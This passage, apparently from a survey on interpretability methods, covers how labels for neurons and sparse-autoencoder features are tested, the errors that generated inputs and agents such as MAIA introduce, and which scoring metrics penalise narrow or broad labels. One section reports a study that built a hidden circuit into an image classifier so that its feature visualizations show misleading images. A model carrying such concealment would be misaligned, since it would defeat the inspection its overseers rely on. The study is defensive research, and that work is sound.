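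Because DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the descriptions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge them again on the same evidence. The two models agreed on 87.1 percent of pass decisions for outputs and 80.4 percent for functional descriptions. Two of the paper's authors also rated 40 functional descriptions without seeing the scores, and their pass decisions matched the judge's in 95.0 and 92.5 percent of cases. This agreement is good, but the raters knew the project and did not check the output scores separately.

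### How often the two ends differ

Of the 250 features, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these 215 into three groups and found that 70.7 percent had different meanings at the input and output.

| Relation | Share | Activates on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
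| Shift: different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

The first two groups are hard to tell apart. One feature activates on Mswati III, the king of Swaziland, and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King". Liu and colleagues count this as a shift, but another reader might say the concept stays the same. The two human raters chose the same group for only 70 percent of the features they saw.

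Gur-Arieh and colleagues did a similar comparison by hand for 100 Gemma features, taking the input descriptions from exemplars and the output descriptions from vocabulary projection. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for another 23 percent, each description covered a different part of the feature's role. For the remaining 13 percent, the descriptions had no clear relation.

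An input label is therefore usually a hint about the feature's effect on the output, but it seldom describes that effect fully. Both studies included only features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, so unrelated input and output descriptions may be more common among SAE features in general.

### Descriptions from weights and circuits

If the weights determine what a feature promotes, they should also help show what activates it. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try this with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate the computation of an MLP block using features that are mostly inactive. The part of the connection between an earlier feature and a later one that doesn't depend on the text is the dot product **d** · **e**, where **d** is the earlier feature's output direction and **e** is the later feature's encoder direction.

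The first method, WeightLens, works through the layers in order. It compares a feature's encoder direction with the model's input representation of every token and keeps only the tokens with exceptionally strong matches. It then adds the tokens found for earlier features that connect exceptionally strongly to this one. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token and drops those that don't activate the feature. The output half of the description comes from vocabulary projection and isn't checked this way.

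WeightLens needs neither a corpus nor a language model to write the text, but it found validated descriptions for only 32.7 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B, 58.8 percent in GPT-2 Small and 25.4 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. The other features mostly depend on context, which single tokens can't supply. For the features it could describe, language models wrote activating text from its descriptions at least as well as from exemplar labels, but exemplar labels better covered the rest of what activated the features.

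The second method, CircuitLens, starts from corpus excerpts and traces which earlier words contributed to the activation through attention heads. It also lets the model continue the text and estimates how much the feature contributed to each new token. One feature in layer 21 activates on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly contributes to the phrases that come next, such as "the basis of" after "shall be conducted on". A reader who saw only the excerpts would take it for a preposition feature.

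These contributions are estimates that treat the nonlinear parts of the model as constant. In a steering test, every method's descriptions, including exemplar labels, scored low on predicting the effect of a single feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that other transcoder features compensate when one changes, and that changing groups of features would give more reliable results. Until someone does that, CircuitLens can help researchers decide where to look for an effect, but it doesn't prove that the effect exists.

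### What a single steering run can miss

Even an intervention can support the wrong description of a unit if it uses only one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose top exemplars suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", a statement by the model that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model wrote such disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. Strong amplification reduced the rate to zero. At half that strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, steering a similar feature in the negative direction produced coherent text with a collective "we" in place of the disclaimer.

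Testing features one at a time can also hide an effect. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features separately, the model still wrote normal recipes and instructions for changing a tire. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 texts were sentence skeletons filled with placeholders. Distorting the internal state by the same amount in random directions produced such text in only 6 of 2,400 cases. Without that control, the size of the change alone could have explained the damage.

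*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that between 2.7 and 46 percent of features, depending on the layer, appeared to do nothing at any strength tested. A researcher who reports no effect should therefore say which strengths and prompts the test covered.

### Which uses need an output test

Choosing features for steering requires testing their effect on the output, because activations are a poor guide to which features will work. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients used to find features with measured steering effects. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and had the opposite sign in 21 to 50 percent of cases.

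A quick output test can remove many bad candidates. Arad and colleagues amplify each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the tokens from its vocabulary projection become likely. They report that dropping features with low scores makes steering two to three times better. On the public steering benchmark AxBench, that is the improvement over the benchmark's published SAE results. Compared with their own unfiltered features, scores rose at best from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (about 1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (about 1.2 times).

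Liu and colleagues also tried the filter on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, with a different judge and different settings, and found no benefit. Selecting features by DAFI's descriptions scored 30.5 percent higher than using the filter and 23.2 percent higher than no selection, which implies that the filter did slightly worse than no selection. The output test should therefore use the model and task the feature is intended for.

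A researcher who plans to edit a model by switching a unit off needs to test switching it off, because this may not have the opposite effect of amplifying it. To claim that the model normally uses a unit, the researcher also has to keep the unit's activation within its normal range. Forcing the activation far higher shows what effect the direction can have, perhaps at a level that no real text produces. Replacing the unit's activation with its activation from another prompt, as Huang and colleagues did, stays closer to normal conditions.

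Monitoring doesn't need an output test. It relies on activations, so the cat feature can flag text about cats regardless of its effect on the next word. Its input description needs good recall and precision. The same applies when searching for features that detect a topic. Output descriptions are needed to find features that make the model produce a topic, because someone looking for affectionate language would skip a feature described as "cat words" even if it promotes such language.

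A label can mislead when it combines evidence about what activates a feature with evidence about what the feature promotes. Neuronpedia used both a Gemma feature's exemplars and its promoted tokens to label it "Game balance and nerfs" (a nerf is a change that weakens part of a game). According to Liu and colleagues, the feature activates on game mechanics in general and promotes the words "balance" and "nerf". Someone who relied on this label to build a monitor would expect the feature to detect a much narrower range of text than it does.

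## Errors that synthesized tests introduce

A synthesized test supports a label only if the input contains what the tester thinks it contains and the unit would respond the same way to a natural input with that content. Even then, a poor choice of tests can make a wrong label look right.

### Pictures that don't match the request

Image generators and editors often fail to follow the prompt. Rott Shaham and colleagues show several such failures in the tools used by their agent MAIA. The editor, InstructPix2Pix, left in objects it was supposed to remove, removed the wrong object, or changed too much or too little of the picture. It also had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was unreliable when a prompt named something to leave out, as in "a flagpole without a flag". These errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong label.

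Suppose a unit has an activation of 12 on bow ties and 1 on everything else. An agent asks for ten portraits of men without bow ties, but four of the pictures include one anyway. The average activation is

0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.4

which looks like a moderate response to men in suits. A failed edit does more damage, because a minimal pair has only one edited picture. If the bow tie is still there, the activation stays near 12 and the agent rejects the correct label.

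Signs of this error include activations for a single prompt that fall into two separate groups, here near 12 and near 1, and an edit that barely changes the activation. Experimenters can check for it by looking at each picture before reading its activation, or by having a vision model that hasn't seen the prompt list the contents, and then discarding the pictures that don't match the prompt. MAIA's instructions also tell the agent to ask for replacements ("replace the bow tie with a plain shirt") instead of removals. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that this helps but some failures remain.

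Text is easier to check because a program can search a sentence for a forbidden word, but a word search doesn't work for abstract labels such as "reasoning".

### Looking only for agreement

An agent that favors a label tends to write inputs that fit it. If the unit responds to a broader concept, these inputs all activate it, and the agent becomes more confident in a label that is too narrow. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* reports that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis.

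A score can have the same bias. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates images from a proposed concept and measures

activation rate = generated images that strongly activate the neuron / all images generated from the concept

If a neuron responds to any round orange object, the labels "oranges", "basketballs" and "pumpkins" would each get an activation rate of 1. The rate can therefore show only that a label is too broad, not too narrow, because some images of a label that is too broad would fail to activate the neuron.

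A reader can check for this bias by counting the recorded tests that should leave the unit inactive if the label is correct. If there are none, or if they all involve unrelated subjects, the label has not been seriously tested. The remedy is to write boundary tests, ideally with inputs that should activate the unit under one plausible label but not under another. For example, a picture of a basketball should activate a unit that detects "round orange objects" but not one that detects "oranges".

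Some recent agents have rules that make them state hypotheses or predictions before testing. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) has to state three to five plausible hypotheses in every round before it proposes experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the agent writes down the result it expects before it runs a validation test, and it can go back to forming hypotheses if the test fails. Both agents study parts of circuits, mostly by intervening inside the model, but the rules would work equally well for input tests. For example, if an agent thinks a unit detects clock times and predicts no activation on "John 3:16", it can't afterwards explain an activation by treating the verse as a kind of clock time.

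MAIA has a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the images, which keeps the agent from seeing bow ties in a picture just because it expects them. This doesn't prevent bias in the choice of pictures, which the agent still makes itself. If the agent chooses only pictures that show an orange, even an unbiased description of the set will be "oranges".

### Conclusions from one or two inputs

In one run, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated the unit more strongly than the exemplars did, then stopped experimenting and returned a label specific to that image. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that the agent sometimes does this instead of testing whether a more general label fits. MAIA's design may encourage the behavior, because its log can include an instruction to keep experimenting while activations are below a threshold taken from the exemplars, and a single image above the threshold removes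 that instruction.

High activations also occur by chance. Suppose a unit responds to animals, and its activation on pictures of animals averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2, whatever the setting. An agent generates one picture in each of 20 settings. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 20 will on average be

8 + 1.87 × 2 = 11.7

The agent sees a value far above 8 and concludes that the setting matters. With five pictures per setting, the standard deviation of each setting's average falls to 0.9, and the highest average is only about 9.7. New pictures for the setting with the highest average would bring that average back to around 8.

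A detail in a unit's label may be an error if it comes from a single input. To check it, the researcher repeats the test with new inputs that have the detail and others that differ only in lacking it.

A short run of successes is also weak evidence. Suppose every positive test so far has activated the unit. The table shows the highest true failure rate that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time.

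| Positive tests, all successful | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Ten sentences that a language model writes in one response often resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than ten independent tests would.

### Meanings that no test reaches

More tests don't help if the agent never tries the right kind of input. The agent bases its inputs on its hypotheses, and a polysemantic unit may have a second meaning unrelated to the first. A unit that responds to both clock times and Korean text would pass every positive and boundary test for clock times. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a behavior may exist even when their agent, MAIA, finds no evidence of it.

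A label that scores well on written tests but doesn't fit some of the corpus text that activates the unit is the usual sign. Finding such text requires a random sample of activating excerpts from the whole range of activations, because a second meaning may have no place among the top exemplars. If it accounts for 10 percent of the activating excerpts, the chance that a random sample misses it completely is

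- 0.9²⁰ = 12 percent with 20 excerpts
- 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5 percent with 50 excerpts

Reading 50 excerpts is therefore a cheap check for any meaning that common, provided that the corpus contains it.

An agent can also overlook a result it already has, as GPT-4 did with "train" in *FIND*.

### Labels that shrink too far

When a positive test fails, an agent usually narrows the label, which is a mistake if the test itself was bad. For example, a unit for vehicles may have a low activation on a generated picture of a tram because the tram is tiny or misshapen. An agent that trusts this one picture will write "vehicles except trams". Before adding an exclusion, it should test several new pictures of trams and check them for such flaws.

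A high threshold has a similar effect because it turns weak activations into failures. Suppose a unit has these activations:

| Input | Activation | Active if the threshold is 5 | Active if the threshold is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 10 | yes | yes |
| cello | 8 | yes | yes |
| flute | 4 | no | yes |
| trumpet | 3 | no | yes |
| bicycle | 0.2 | no | no |

With a threshold of 5, half the maximum, the label "bowed string instruments" passes, and flutes and trumpets count as successful boundary tests. With a threshold of 1, "musical instruments" is the better label. Either label can be useful, but a reader of the first would wrongly assume the unit is inactive on flutes.

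One sign that a label is too narrow is that it excludes an input with a much higher activation than unrelated inputs, like the flute compared with the bicycle. Another is that it reads like a list of the words the agent happened to test, as SAGE's explanation with "Darmstadt" and "hamstring" does. Scoring the label again at a lower threshold can catch this error. So can counting how many activating corpus excerpts the label still covers, since narrowing can raise the score on written tests while recall falls.

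### Templates that leave out the context

Short test sentences make it easy to change one thing at a time, but some units activate only with more context than a template provides. For example, one feature was active on certain tokens only after the word "Despite".

When a template leaves out context that a unit needs, the error is easy to recognize if exemplars are available, because a word that activates the unit in the corpus has no effect in the template. The researcher can then shorten a real excerpt step by step to find the missing context. Suppose a unit's activation on "bank" is 9.0 in a full passage about a river, 8.8 when only the last 20 words remain, and 0.4 when only the last five remain. The context that the unit needs must be in the 15 words removed by the last cut, and the researcher can edit those next. This also shows how long the test sentences have to be.

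### Optimized images and human predictions

A unit may also respond differently to artificial inputs because they are artificial. The early evidence comes from optimized images. *Feature Visualization* uses these computer-adjusted pictures to separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs with it.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well optimized images help people predict what activates a channel of the image classifier InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images with very high and very low activations, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. They were right 82 percent of the time with optimized reference images and 92 percent with natural ones. With natural images they were also more confident, and their correct answers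 came about 3.7 seconds faster. When they saw only one reference image, they were right 65 percent of the time with an optimized image and 73 percent with a natural one. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels known for clear optimized images made no significant difference.

This task favors exemplars because the new photographs came from the same kind of collection as the exemplars. If spiders always sit on webs in the photographs, a participant who mistakes a web unit for a spider unit will still choose correctly.

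A second experiment made this kind of coincidence less helpful. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, which requires knowing which part of the picture the unit responds to. If optimized images isolate causes, they should have an advantage in this task.

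| Reference images | Correct choice between two photographs | Correct choice between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | 82% | 67–68% |
| Corpus exemplars | 92% | 66–67% |
| Both kinds together | not tested | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Optimized images had no significant advantage over exemplars, and reference images of either kind helped only a little. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object remained visible would have been right 63 percent of the time. The experts who had designed the task scored at most 6 points higher than the online participants. Fixed-size patches can't cover exactly the part of an image that matters, which limits how well anyone could do. Still, the result counts against the claim that optimized images give people a better causal understanding of a unit.

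### Different routes to the same activation

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a model can make its optimized images meaningless. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether an input is a photograph or an image being optimized. On photographs, the circuit's final unit responds to feathers. During optimization, the circuit switches that unit to a different signal, and the resulting image shows a donut. Doing this for the whole last layer changed the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With another method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a different network nearly the same optimized image without changing its accuracy.

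That result required deliberately manipulating the network, so they also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. If the optimized image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The optimized images scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimized cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Scores rose only in the last third.

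Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images don't explain how networks process natural images. That is a fair conclusion about the path natural images take through the network, but an optimized image still shows an input that activates the unit.

They also prove a more general limit. Suppose a viewer knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations, say 10 and 0, and the images that produce them. If the viewer guesses 5 for every other image, no guess will be off by more than 5. Without further knowledge of the unit, no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error, because two networks can share these extremes and respond differently to every other image. The proof doesn't depend on how the extreme images were found, so it also applies to someone who knows only the top exemplar. In both cases the remedy is to measure more inputs across the whole range.

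Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them. These results are now mainly of historical interest for active testing, because agents such as MAIA use image generators that produce far more natural pictures. The comparison across layers would work for those pictures too.

### Do today's generated inputs look natural to a unit?

Some recent evidence comes from neuroscience, where researchers use the same procedure on brain cells. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used digital twins, which are networks that predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. They described each neuron in words and generated images from the description. In visual area V4, images meant to activate a neuron drove 96.1 percent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with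 about 10 percent for random images. Generated images can therefore match the strongest natural ones, at least in the digital twins, but the twins may be less accurate on generated images.

*NeuroVolve* (2025) generated images intended to produce either a high or a low response in a chosen target in the human brain. In three mid-level visual areas, both kinds produced stronger responses than natural images, perhaps because of their bright colors and textures. A unit in a vision model could also respond to the style of generated images. Suppose a generator's style adds 3 to a unit's activation, so that generated pictures of the tested concept give 9, unrelated generated pictures give 4, and unrelated photographs give 1. Comparing the generated pictures of the concept with the photographs suggests that the concept adds 8, but it adds only 5. The controls therefore need to come from the same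 generator as the positive tests.

For units in vision models, the evidence is less direct. MAIA's labels came close to the experts' on generated images for two models but fell behind on ImageNet photographs, so results on generated images don't always carry over. MAIA's success with dog breeds was also a favorable case, because the classifier's training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of the generator that MAIA used. The researchers also told the agent what kind of images the classifier had been trained on, to keep it from testing unfamiliar breeds or poses.

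Generated text can read naturally and still be unrepresentative. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had their generator write text to reproduce internal states recorded on real passages. A separate language model found the results slightly more probable than the original passages, and a judge rated them at least as coherent in 67 percent of comparisons. But labels based on the same generator's texts for SAE features missed most of the activating corpus excerpts because the texts varied too little, which a fluency test would not have caught.

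### The reply from supporters of active testing

Supporters of synthesized tests can answer that most of these errors come from particular tools and habits, not from testing itself. Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them, and they expect it to improve as the tools do. Experiments have tested some of the proposed remedies. Starting from exemplars has the clearest support, from both *FIND* and MAIA's ablation study. MAIA scored higher on two models when it used a better image generator, and DAFI, which uses boundary tests, outscored SAGE, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the remedy. The ablation study varied only the sources of images, so it doesn't show how much bias the blind descriptions remove.

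The self-check in SAIA combines several of these ideas. Li and colleagues also keep the suspected attribute constant within each of the two sets of test prompts while varying other details, so an incidental detail is less likely to distinguish the sets. SAIA outperforms versions without the self-check, which supports the procedure as a whole but does not show how much the separate prompt writer contributes.

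Generated text has also outperformed corpus text in one task. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built steering directions for 334 known concepts and asked a language model to pick the right concept out of ten after reading eight texts. The model chose correctly for 95.8 percent of the directions when the texts were generated and for 61.4 percent when they were the best matches from 10 million tokens of corpus text. Because the model only has to recognize the right concept among ten, the task doesn't penalize texts that show only one aspect of the concept.

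*Automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post, reports a less favorable result. It reviewed exemplar-based explanations of 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE and judged that 38 percent failed, some because they were too broad or too narrow and others because they were factually wrong. It then introduced an agent that could test hypotheses, steer the model and revise its explanations. The agent only matched the scores of Delphi, EleutherAI's exemplar-based pipeline. The agent's tests may have added about as many errors as they removed, or the scores may have missed real improvements. The second explanation is plausible because human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than both the agent and Delphi.

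## Scoring an explanation fairly

An agent that only matches an exemplar method may still have written better labels, because the result depends on how the labels are scored. The timetable unit, for example, responds to digits on either side of a colon. Suppose that 1,000 excerpts in a corpus activate it, of which 900 contain clock times and 100 contain Bible verse references, match results or ratios. Another 300 excerpts give a time in words and do not activate it. All 20 top exemplars contain clock times, and eight of them are about trains.

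An exemplar method labels the unit "clock times". A hasty agent describes it as "train times in digits", which covers 200 of the activating excerpts, and a thorough agent describes it correctly.

| Score | "Clock times" | "Train times in digits" | "Digits on either side of a colon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top exemplars that fit the label | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Share of sentences written from the label that activate the unit | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
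| F1 over the whole corpus | 0.82 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Agreement with top exemplars measures only recall at the top of the ranking. It gives the thorough agent no credit for correcting "clock times". It also favors exemplar labelling, because the explainer writes the label to fit this kind of example. The label "recipes" got its perfect score in much the same way.

Testing whether text written to fit a label activates the unit measures the label's precision, so the hasty agent gets a perfect score even though its label misses 80 percent of the activating excerpts. This score favors agents, as it favored SAGE, because an agent spends much of its run looking for a description whose examples activate the unit.

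F1 and correlation do not inherently favor either approach when computed over all inputs, but they depend on the corpus. In a collection of sermons, 900 of the 1,000 activating excerpts might be Bible verses. The label "clock times" would then have a recall of 0.1 instead of 0.9, even though the unit and label are the same.

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues show that most published scores compare two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the unit's activations, and the other records whether the label fits each input. This shared format let them run the same two tests on 18 scores.

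The missing labels test and the extra labels test both start with a label that describes the unit well. The first randomly removes half of the inputs that the label covers, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The second adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

The problem shows up in an invented unit whose activation is 1 on 100 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. The narrow label covers 50 of those 100 inputs, and the broad label covers all 100 plus 100 others. The correct label gets 1 on every score in the table. The last two columns show how often the score fell noticeably (by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1) for real units, averaged over eight settings in vision and language models.

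| Score | Narrow label, invented unit | Broad label, invented unit | Real units: fell with missing labels | Real units: fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 | 24% | 70% |
| AUC, active against inactive inputs | 0.75 | 0.995 | 95% | 59% |
| AUC, fitting against other inputs | 0.997 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
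| Difference in mean activation | 0.995 | 0.50 | 60% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99% | 100% |

The first AUC is the chance that an active input fits the label better than an inactive one. The second is the chance that an input that fits the label has a higher activation than one that doesn't.

To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 percent of units in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones. Only five of the 18 passed: correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall). One weakness of cosine similarity is that adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the score.

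Most of the failures occur because units activate rarely. In the invented example, 9,800 inputs neither activate the unit nor fit even the broad label, and these easy cases dominate accuracy. For simulated units that were active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every score except recall was sensitive to the extra labels. SAE features usually activate on a much smaller share of inputs.

Correlation also fails if the sample is poorly chosen. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested it on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, a mixture like the one behind the simulation score, it detected the extra labels on real units only 60 percent of the time. This is because a few random inputs seldom include one that the label wrongly covers, as Huang and colleagues illustrated with the years 2000 and 2001.

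The tests use random subsets, but the errors in real labels are meaningful, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They still treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

They also checked how well each score picks out the right label for units with a known concept, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 means that every correct pairing of unit and label outscored every incorrect one, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 0.81 and precision 0.80. Recall averaged 0.67, and correlation measured on top-activating and random inputs averaged 0.66. Precision did nearly as well as F1 despite failing a sanity check, probably because most of the wrong labels named a different concept. Precision's bias matters more when the candidate labels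 are similar, as an agent's first and final drafts usually are.

### Why generated inputs favor narrow labels

An evaluator who generates pictures from a label usually counts those pictures as fitting the label and all the control pictures as not fitting it, but some controls may fit too. If the label is "dog" and 50 of 1,000 control photographs contain a dog, the evaluator wrongly counts those 50 as not fitting.

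Recall and F1 would be misleading with such incomplete data. Evaluators therefore tend to choose scores that missing labels barely affect, but these scores also barely fall when a label is too narrow. The MAIA evaluation compared mean activations, and the LINE evaluation used the second kind of AUC in the table. Both scores suit generated pictures, but neither would fall much if a unit that responds to all red fruit were labeled "strawberry".

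Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining the two, as Huang and colleagues did. Another remedy is to have a separate model judge whether the label fits each input, including the controls, instead of assuming that each picture matches the prompt that produced it.

### A comparison over the whole activation range

Correlation over a full image collection avoids both biases, but people have to judge whether the label fits each image. For one neuron and one label, three ratings on each of 50,000 images cost about $600. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced this to $2.16 in *Beyond Top Activations* and used the cheaper procedure to compare five labelling methods on 200 neurons.

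Judging a small random sample would not work. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a sample of 180 has an 84 percent chance of containing none of them. The researchers used importance sampling instead, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Correlation is the average, over all images, of

(activation − mean) / standard deviation × (fit − mean) / standard deviation

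where fit is 1 if the label fits the image and 0 if it doesn't. Images with a large product matter most. Nobody knows the fit in advance, so SigLIP, a model that rates how well text matches an image, supplies an estimate. The sampler uses this estimate for 80 percent of its probability and spreads the other 20 percent evenly over all images. An image that it draws 100 times as often as a plain random sample would counts for one hundredth as much in the average.

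The raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, made errors in about 23 percent of their judgments. For a rare concept, even a majority vote produces mostly false positives. Suppose that a concept has a 5 percent chance of being in an image and two of three raters say that it is there. Bayes' rule gives

0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) = 0.15

so the concept is probably absent, although a majority voted for it. If all three raters agree, the probability rises to 0.66. The researchers used these probabilities in place of votes. In one version, every image starts from the same 5 percent, and in the other, SigLIP's estimate for the particular image replaces it.

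Importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian step cut the number of ratings by a factor of about three. In a trial on ten neurons with known image labels, estimates that included SigLIP were off by about 20 percent on average, compared with about 25 percent for estimates from the ratings alone.

### Which methods did best

The study covered a late layer in each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. An automatic comparison that used SigLIP instead of the raters first narrowed eight versions of the methods to five. This stage eliminated Network Dissection and MILAN, which had low scores.

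Four of the five finalists appeared earlier: MAIA, DnD, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The fifth, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the images, using SigLIP's estimates of which concepts each image contains. For the human study, each of its explanations contained only one concept.

Three people rated each of 180 images for every combination of neuron and label. With 100 neurons per model and five methods, there were 1,000 combinations, and the total cost was $2,160. The table gives the average correlations.

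| Method | ResNet-50, ratings and SigLIP | ResNet-50, ratings alone | ViT-B/16, ratings and SigLIP | ViT-B/16, ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, and MAIA came last in three. Neither MAIA nor DnD, the methods that use a language model, outperformed the simpler methods overall. Using several concepts per neuron, which only the automatic comparison tested, raised the score of Linear Explanations from 0.241 to 0.377 on ResNet-50 and from 0.297 to 0.349 on ViT-B/16.

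Linear Explanations' lead over MAIA is solid, since it is statistically significant for both models even with the ratings alone. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain because Linear Explanations learned its labels from SigLIP, which also contributes to the first and third columns. With the ratings alone, this lead is not significant for either model (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43).

Most methods also generated their labels from the same ImageNet validation images that the raters judged, although the group's guidelines call for separate data. Overfitting was probably slight, with 50,000 images and one concept per label, but any benefit from it would have gone mainly to Linear Explanations, which fits activations on the whole image set.

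*Beyond Top Activations* gives two reasons for the weak results of MAIA and DnD. Both methods focus on highly activating inputs, which makes their labels too specific, and the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron. MAIA wrote the best label for one ResNet-50 neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but returned "Undetermined Selectivity" for some others.

Covering the whole activation range isn't enough by itself. The clustered method of La Rosa and colleagues also covers it, but scored only 0.151 and 0.057 in the automatic comparison. The method takes its concepts from Broden, which lacks names for the animal species that many of these neurons respond to.

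MAIA had done better in its own evaluation, where pictures generated from its labels produced slightly higher activations than pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels. The two studies used different models and neurons, so the score may not be the only reason the ranking changed. Still, we would expect this change when a score that tolerates narrow labels is replaced by one that penalizes them.

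All the correlations are low. Some neurons in ViT-B/16 had labels that scored above 0.5, including one that seems to activate only on mountain goats. Many neurons in ResNet-50 respond to a wide range of images or are polysemantic, like one that responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could describe them well.

### What the comparison cost and where it may not apply

The first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reports that MAIA cost about $65 for 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for 100 ViT-B/16 neurons. These runs used GPT-4o, a cheaper and stronger model than the one MAIA originally used. The costs include repeat runs for about 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, for which the first run produced no description.

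At those rates, labelling all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer would cost about $1,300, and all 3,072 in the ViT-B/16 layer about $3,600. Computing time differed even more. The researchers estimate that labelling the whole ResNet-50 layer on one graphics card would take MAIA 255 hours, Linear Explanations one hour and CLIP-Dissect five minutes.

The results may not apply to SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model methods to do better on these features because they are less polysemantic and their top inputs describe them more fully. The study also covered only late layers of two ImageNet classifiers. Network Dissection might have done better on early layers or on a model trained to recognize scenes, because Broden has more suitable words for those.

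Another limitation is that the raters weren't experts, which may favor simple labels over ones that need specialist knowledge. Their agreement beyond chance was also low, at 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the trial neurons.

A separate test without raters supports part of the ranking. For each category in three other image collections, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest to the category's name and measured how well its activation predicted that category. Neurons chosen through Linear Explanations did best in all three collections, though on scenes the lead over CLIP-Dissect was only 0.727 to 0.726. The test did not include MAIA.

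### Comparing an agent with published answers

Some evaluations score an explanation by comparing it with one that experts wrote earlier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows problems that can arise with this method. Its agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studies attention heads and MLP blocks, but the same problems apply to single units.

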